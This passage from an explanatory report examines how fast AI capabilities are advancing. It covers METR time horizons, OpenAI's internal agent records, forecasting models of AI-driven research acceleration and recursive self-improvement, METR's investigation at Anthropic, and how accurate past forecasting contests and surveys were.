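Lee points out that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, where the outcome may take months to become clear. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic also concerns easily measured tasks, as Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

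METR's capability update of 20 November 2026 included two tasks that are harder to check. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, said he was not surprised and welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

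These tasks test an assumption behind many capability forecasts, that progress on checkable work carries over to the rest of research. In November 2026, it had not carried over far enough for an agent to design an evaluation that METR wanted. But a result of zero doesn't show how fast agents are improving, and neither did the near-zero scores on ARC-AGI-3 in March. METR would have to repeat the task with later models to measure that, and it would help to know how often its researchers find a human colleague's design useful.

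METR has also tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of people and agents in open-ended research. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive*, is the budget at which people and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. The calculation includes human wages, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments.

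The test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

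Six models then tried to improve on the 78th record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so even the best agent was worth paying for only on a small budget. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could be used in principle, but many were unoriginal.

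This design measures usefulness better than a pass rate does, because it includes the cost of failed attempts by both humans and agents. But the cost of the human work is uncertain, and the agents started after volunteers had found dozens of improvements. None of the six models belonged to the Fable or Astra families, which led the field by November.

### What OpenAI recorded in its own research

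Companies can also examine the work their staff already give to agents. For its September post *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to read researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

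A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. It reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success depended heavily on the type of task. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two that appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT.

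| Type of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Differences in task length may explain part of the spread. Broader categories varied less. For August to October, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

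OpenAI's researchers want these agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each calendar day, up from half a day in May. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports a poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

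However, the researchers do not pay for their own use of the agents, and the surveys asked about hypothetical trades. The developers in METR's trial had also thought AI was helping them. OpenAI's records do not show how long the same researchers would have taken without agents, so they are better evidence of capability on real tasks than of time saved.

### Naam's gap between benchmarks and workplaces

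In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that the usual charts badly overstate what agents can do. Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini Argon, though for only one period. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

He compares these lengths with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index, so an index score can be converted into an expected horizon for a model that METR has not measured. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their respective workplace figures.

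If this gap stayed constant, capabilities would reach the workplace later than forecast, but by a fixed delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months each, so a capability forecast for January 2028 would reach the workplace in September 2029. But Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the delay grows every year, and the benchmark trend is a poor guide to work in 2030.

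### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the conversion, which relies on a rule fitted to earlier models. Claude Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. This comparison understates the gap, because Mythos Preview was older than the models OpenAI's researchers had in October.

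Human time also means something different in the two measurements. METR's task lengths are for a skilled person who is new to the project, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's classifier may have estimated the time for an OpenAI researcher who already knows the code. If so, and if the full tenfold difference applies, 16 minutes at OpenAI corresponds to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale. The gap with the converted benchmark figure then shrinks from 33-fold to about threefold, which is less than seven months of progress at one doubling every four months. The true gap is probably larger, because ten is the upper end of the range.

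Naam raised OpenAI's figure, which works against his argument, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. The size of this correction greatly affects the 80% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a success curve as shallow as OpenAI's in October, the agent's 80% horizon on possible tasks would be nearly three times the measured one. If one request in five is impossible, there is no 80% horizon, however good the agent is. Naam reports that the uncertainty does not change his main conclusions.

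What counts as human time and a fixed share of impossible requests both affect the level of the horizon but not its doubling time, so neither would explain slower growth. The table uses OpenAI's published success rates for a rough check on growth. It applies METR's formula to the two groups of tasks, treating their lengths as 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale).

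| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculated 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's recent trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam's claim of slow growth therefore holds at 80%, the success rate he chose, but not at 50%. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending a curve through two points down to much shorter tasks, although the October result happens to equal Naam's adjusted figure.

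Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach one working day in late 2028 if it doubled every five months, but not until 2034 if it doubled every 19 months. METR's benchmark has shown similar growth at both success rates, so a lasting difference in growth between them in the workplace would seriously undermine forecasts extrapolated from the benchmark.

A change in the tasks could produce such a split even if the agents' progress hadn't slowed. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, and that agents were doing 11 times as much work per researcher as in May. Agents were almost certainly getting tasks that nobody would have given them before. Suppose that in March 80% of the tasks in one length group were routine, and agents completed 27% of the routine tasks and 7% of the messy ones. The overall rate would be 23%. If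 by October only 40% were routine, and agents completed 70% of the routine tasks and 30% of the messy ones, the overall rate would be 46%. With the March mix of tasks, the October rate would have been 62%.

Researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents and stopped delegating the rest, which would make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI warns that part of the measured improvement may reflect changes in what people delegate. To separate these changes from improvements in the models, a company could keep a fixed random sample of real requests from one month, run each new model on all of them, and have the original researchers mark the results without knowing which model produced them.

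Such a test would show whether agents are getting better at real tasks, but a company would still have to measure whether its research moves faster as a result. OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's since late 2024. TechRadar cautions that the two indexes combine different tests, so the difference is weak evidence of faster progress. Most of the growth in agent use also came after May 2026, too late to have much effect on an average that starts in August 2025.

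## How do other models project the pace, including AI's own part in AI research?

A trend line that depends only on the date gives the same forecast for 2028 whether AI companies double their spending or halve it, and whether or not agents take over part of the research. Some forecasters therefore predict agents' success from other measurements, such as a model's scores on ordinary tests. Others base their forecasts on what companies put into research, including work done by AI itself.

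### Regression on compute, dates and other scores

Agent benchmarks are expensive to run, and most older models score near zero on them, but results on ordinary tests exist for far more models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used these ordinary results to make forecasts. They collected standard test scores for about a hundred public models and used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The leading combination serves as a measure of general ability. Within one family of models, each tenfold increase in training compute raised this measure by about the same amount.

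The second step converts ability into a success rate with an S-shaped curve:

log-odds of success = *c* + *d* × ability

This projection has the same form as METR's, but uses ability instead of task length. Ruan and his coauthors found that GPT-4's results on agent tasks could have been predicted from simpler tests without tools.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Some methods predicted a score directly from compute or release date, while others first estimated a measure of ability. The team tested them on 38 models, fitting each method to some of the models and predicting the scores of the rest. For their own forecasts, they used release date to predict a model's Elo rating, then used that rating to predict agent success. The Elo rating summarises how often people prefer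 one model's answers to another's.

Suppose the best agent's rating rises by 100 points a year, and each 100 points adds 1.39 to the log-odds of success on some benchmark. If the best agent today succeeds 50% of the time, the best agent will succeed 80% of the time in a year and 94% in two years. Ability rises steadily, but the success rate gains 30 percentage points in the first year and 14 in the second.

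Regression on release dates also depends on which models the forecaster includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits eight kinds of curve, including a straight line, to data selected in four ways. One of these ways draws straight lines between successive record scores. Without this interpolation, more frequent releases can look like faster improvement.

### How the forecast for SWE-bench Verified turned out

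In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent writes a fix that must pass the project's own tests. They forecast a score of 54% for an agent with a simple scaffold and little tuning, and 87% for the best agent.

| Forecast for the start of 2026 | Predicted | Closest result | Error |
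|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | about 74% | 20 points too low |
| Best agent | 87% | about 81% | 6 points too high |

Both results are for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported the higher one, and the lower one comes from the benchmark's maintainers, who run every model in the same minimal scaffold. The forecasters had used a different scaffold.

The forecast for the best agent was fairly good, given that it was made almost a year ahead, when the field had just adopted reasoning models. The other forecast was poor, and the team had warned that it might be too cautious because the method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. Together, the two errors show that the method overestimated the gain from a better scaffold and more tuning. It implied a gain of 33 points, but the actual gain was about seven because the newer models needed much less help.

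An S-curve that rises towards 100% will also tend to overshoot near the top if some tasks are faulty. If 7% of the tasks had been impossible to pass, the predicted 87% would have become 81%. Forecasting this score correctly is also not the same as forecasting useful work correctly. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' fixes that passed this benchmark's tests.

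### Compute, algorithms and researchers

Regressions take the growth of compute, or the passing of time, as given, while models driven by inputs break progress down further. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes capability as depending on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains with four times as much compute and its algorithms need a quarter as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises sixteenfold. Researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by having ideas and testing them, which takes both labour and compute for experiments.

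A short example shows what a doubling of research speed would do to a time horizon. Assume that the horizon doubles every four months, that it keeps pace with the logarithm of effective compute, and that training compute and algorithms contribute equally. Then:

new pace = ½ × (relative growth of compute) + ½ × (relative speed of algorithmic progress)

In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute both start at 1 and have equal weight, so doubling labour alone multiplies algorithmic progress by about 1.41 (√2).

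| Change | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4 months |
| Algorithmic progress doubles | 2 | 1.5 | 2.7 months |
| Research labour doubles, same experiment compute | 1.41 | 1.21 | 3.3 months |
| Research labour doubles, but experiments are a strict bottleneck | 1 | 1 | 4 months |
| Algorithmic progress doubles, and training compute stops growing | 2 | 1 | 4 months |

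In the last two rows, a bottleneck cancels the whole gain. A partial bottleneck is more likely. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, a researcher who does everything else twice as fast finishes in three-quarters of the original time, and even infinitely fast work would only cut the original time in half.

Diminishing returns can cancel the gain more slowly. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. If research effort doubles once and then grows at its old rate, the company ends up one doubling of efficiency ahead of its old path, but its pace gradually returns to what it was. The company can sustain a faster pace only if its research effort grows faster. More hiring is unlikely to achieve that, but AI that improves with every release might.

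### The AI Futures Model step by step

The AI Futures Project released a rebuilt version of its forecasting model on 31 December 2025. The AI Futures Model simulates an AI company's research year by year, in a loop:

1. It starts with projections of human researchers and of compute for training models, running experiments and operating AI assistants.
2. It estimates how much coding the AI systems of the day can do, and adds this to the work of human programmers.
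3. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company completes. More of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other.
4. The model multiplies the number of experiments by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments that are worth running and learning from the results.
5. The resulting research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, with diminishing returns as ideas get harder to find.
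6. Efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which sets the coding ability and research taste of the next AI systems. The loop then returns to the second step.

The model uses METR's time horizon to estimate when an AI system will become an automated coder, which can take over an AI company's coding work. That date depends heavily on how long the horizon must be, and on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much research progress as the one before or less. Requiring a horizon of 100 work-years instead of one work-month adds about ten doublings, or almost three and a half years at four months each.

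After coding is automated, the outcome depends mainly on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. If AI's taste improves quickly with effective compute, faster research improves it further, which speeds up research again. If it improves slowly, the company has unlimited programmers but lacks good experiments and the compute to run them. No current test measures research taste well, so this part of the model relies largely on the modellers' judgement.

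Thomas Kwa at METR built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model with eight parameters. In February 2026 he estimated that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's notes. Fewer parameters make it easier to see which assumption produced the date, but because Kwa's model shares its structure with the AI Futures Model, agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

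### The criticism of the original AI 2027 model

The timelines model behind *AI 2027* was cruder. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly criticized a curve in the model on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

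The starting length matters little on such a curve, as the next table shows. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of one work-month (167 hours).

| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |
| 15 milliseconds | 114 months | 42 months |

Under the assumed curve, an agent that could do only 15 milliseconds' worth of human work would reach month-long tasks only 14 months later than an agent that started at 15 minutes. The forecast barely responds to its main measurement, so it comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also objected that the curve did not match METR's record of earlier models when run backwards, and that there was little evidence for choosing it.

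Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted several corrections but defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI able to do anything a person can do, however long it takes, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because exponential growth can't reach infinity in a finite time.

The reply justifies expecting an upward bend at some point, but it does not show that the bend has begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last. In mid-2025, METR's series of models was too short to settle either question. The rebuilt model still allows for doublings that get easier and easier, through an adjustable parameter, and it ties progress to research inputs. A volunteer did the testing in this case, but Sarma and colleagues call for institutions that routinely test influential models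 this way, because the field has few resolved forecasts to judge them by.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

All of these models need an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research, and until late 2026 most of the evidence came from companies' own statements. On 5 November METR published the results of its investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic invited METR to investigate. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

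According to METR's summary, reproduced in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency, measures of training compute, spending on AI agents, counts of code, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. It says Anthropic refused in a small number of cases where it considered the information too sensitive.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express, the data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes the newer models.

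METR's overall estimate of a roughly doubled pace, with 1.3 and 3 times also plausible, draws partly on evidence that the public cannot see. If the time horizon had doubled every four months at the earlier pace, these figures would imply:

| Pace relative to before | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 1.3 | 3.1 months | 15-fold |
| 2 | 2 months | 64-fold |
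| 3 | 1.3 months | 512-fold |

METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with substantial uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, AI contributed 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Rodriguez reports that METR thought hiring, new data and a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

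The result surprised some forecasters. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

The public cannot check the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under their agreement, METR may say which findings depend on removed material, but not what the material was. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

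*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic and notes that the company was about to sell shares, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Evidence of rapid progress could well please investors. But METR went beyond the company's account, concluding that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, which the company had put at less than a factor of two. According to Rodriguez, METR itself calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures.

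### Is the doubling real?

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index differently. He notes that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that a larger run usually brings a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that if the fitted line allows for a single step at Mythos, progress since then is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In line with Ord's reading, a comment under the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7, which came after Mythos Preview, on the older, slower trend.

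It is hard to tell a one-time jump from a change in the rate of growth with one year of data and a handful of models. Ord's objection weakens the published evidence considerably, but METR says that unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. The weight this unpublished evidence deserves depends on how far one trusts METR's judgement, and METR concedes that readers have to rely on that judgement more than they should.

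Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models rather than its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. If it was catching up, a twofold acceleration at Anthropic would not mean that the whole field had accelerated as much.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, estimated how much faster researchers must be working for overall progress to double. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. (It would be exactly 3 in the example above, where the contributions are equal.) Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the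 estimate to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's answer. But that answer depends heavily on labour's share of the input to algorithmic progress, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Speeding that progress up 2.5-fold would take about four times as much labour if the share were two-thirds, and about 16 times as much if it were one-third.

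The polls are weaker still, and METR treats them as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. In May, METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

Measuring output by counting code avoids self-assessment but raises other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output.

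If researchers spent half their time on coding and needed a fixed amount of other work for every line, even instant coding could only double their output of code. An eightfold rise would rule out such a strict bottleneck. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Kwa's post points out that faster coding also lets people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and he notes that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

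### Faster inputs or better researchers?

Some economists and policy researchers attribute the acceleration to rising inputs. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, cites an observation that Anthropic's capabilities seem to follow its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. In that case, a company could be improving faster while getting less for each dollar, and its acceleration would be little evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

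METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That answers only part of the objection, because companies also buy compute for experiments, and more experiments would speed up algorithmic progress even without help from AI. The two explanations, more compute and help from AI, also overlap because agents run on compute, so some of the spending recorded as compute is spending on AI research labour. To separate them, an outsider would need to know how much of the growth in compute went to experiments, how much went to agents, and what each contributed. METR saw figures on several of these, but its public report leaves out most of the evidence behind its answer.

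The Epoch Capabilities Index has grown faster since April 2024, which is another reason for caution about causes. Epoch AI notes that METR's horizons also began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Reasoning models probably caused both changes, when AI agents were doing much less of the research than they do now. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration about as large as the one METR found. The timing still fits METR's explanation, because the latest acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours.

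### Does the loop sustain itself?

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI helping its developers to AI designing its successors alone. For that reason, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) avoid it as a technical term in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note on a paper they wrote with seven other economists. They ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

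The paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose a 1% gain in capability raises research labour by 2%, each 1% of labour raises research output by 0.5%, and each 1% of research output eventually raises capability by 0.4%. The product is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A 10% gain in capability then leads to a further gain of 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, shrinking toward zero.

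Call this product *k*. As long as *k* is below 1, a simple version of the model settles at:

pace with feedback = pace without feedback / (1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.5, the loop doubles the pace of progress but doesn't keep accelerating it. At 1 or above, each round brings at least as large a gain as the last, so progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that software alone could cause this acceleration, without better chips.

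The same formula also works for METR's estimates. Each row assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, so the pace without feedback is 1 plus a fifth of the amount by which the pace with feedback exceeds 1.

| Overall pace relative to before | Pace without AI's help | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 1.06 | 0.18 |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.2 | 0.40 |
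| 3 (METR's high figure) | 1.4 | 0.53 |

Even the high figure is well below 1, so METR's result is consistent with the paper's conclusion that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. But the table probably understates *k*, because it assumes the feedback has had time to settle and the acceleration is only a year old. Wu and colleagues also think the loops are getting stronger, and they published their rough calculation before METR's investigation ended.

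Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to *k*, his estimate is 0.1 to 0.2, which matches METR's low figure but is well below its central estimate. They therefore disagree largely about how much AI speeds up research today, and better data from AI companies could narrow the gap.

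How *k* will change is much harder to establish. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding and changed its view several times during the investigation. Whitfill and Cunningham write that an acceleration could fade for reasons that include shortages of data, experiments and compute, but they do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

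Whitfill and Cunningham also consider that models might become better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Their paper separates "narrow" from "broad" capabilities because a loop that runs on AI research benchmarks could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy. METR's index could miss such a split because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Whitfill and Cunningham are most uncertain about how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve, and Anthropic removed most of METR's evidence on this question.

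## How accurate were surveys, panels and forecasting contests?

Most forecasts of how much AI will speed up its own development cannot be scored yet. Surveys and contests have a longer record because their organisers ask many people narrow questions whose answers can be checked against a published number within a few years.

### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, the set of exam questions that models later saturated. The other two test whether a program can recognise what happens in a video and whether it can recognise images altered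 to mislead it. Steinhardt scored the first year's forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

The size of the error on the MATH benchmark depended on a single day. The record was about 7% until the developers of a model called Minerva published a score of 50.3% on 30 June, the day of the deadline. If they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters had expected only 21% by June 2023, when the record was 69.6%, so their next forecast would still have been far too low.

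Low pay and software limits may have contributed. Forecasters earned about $20 per question on average, and Hypermind's software limited how wide some of the distributions could be. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, about $2,500 for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

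In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt scored a second round of forecasts, made in mid-2022 after the Minerva result. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Metaculus did best, and Steinhardt judged its forecasts well calibrated. The MATH result fell within the range Hypermind's forecasters gave, but their July 2022 median for MMLU was only 72.5%, and the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution.

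A commenter who took part in the contest skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. On questions like this, outsiders are partly guessing results that people inside AI companies already know.

Steinhardt had published his reasoning in advance, so it could be checked along with his final number. For MATH, he listed possible sources of improvement, such as better prompts and more specialised training data, and estimated how many points each might add. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and the actual gain was about 18. Most of the sources he listed did contribute, but he had forgotten that new models are usually trained on more data as well as being larger.

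### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in these fields and others were "superforecasters". In a later paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute uses this term for people who ranked in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or were highly accurate on the website Good Judgment Open.

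By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result on four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
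| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The experts' figure for the olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

The table is evidence of one large error about the pace of progress rather than four separate errors, because faster progress in language models would make all four results more likely. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about one in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and one in 500 by the experts'.

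The experts may have done better partly because they followed recent results more closely. Steinhardt says that in the first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva had just scored 50%. He thinks some experts may have heard about Minerva in time, and some superforecasters may have run out of time to research the question.

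Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, especially the experts. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected faster progress in AI, which made their AI forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters'.

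Individual participants did worse than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the MATH question, though. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

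### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey about the year 2025 that the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It had 421 respondents, who could skip any question and were recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% of respondents said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this group expected faster AI progress than most.

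The next table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025 and the outcome. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
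| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

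The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. Overall, the benchmark forecasts were good for a year in which most of the scores rose sharply.

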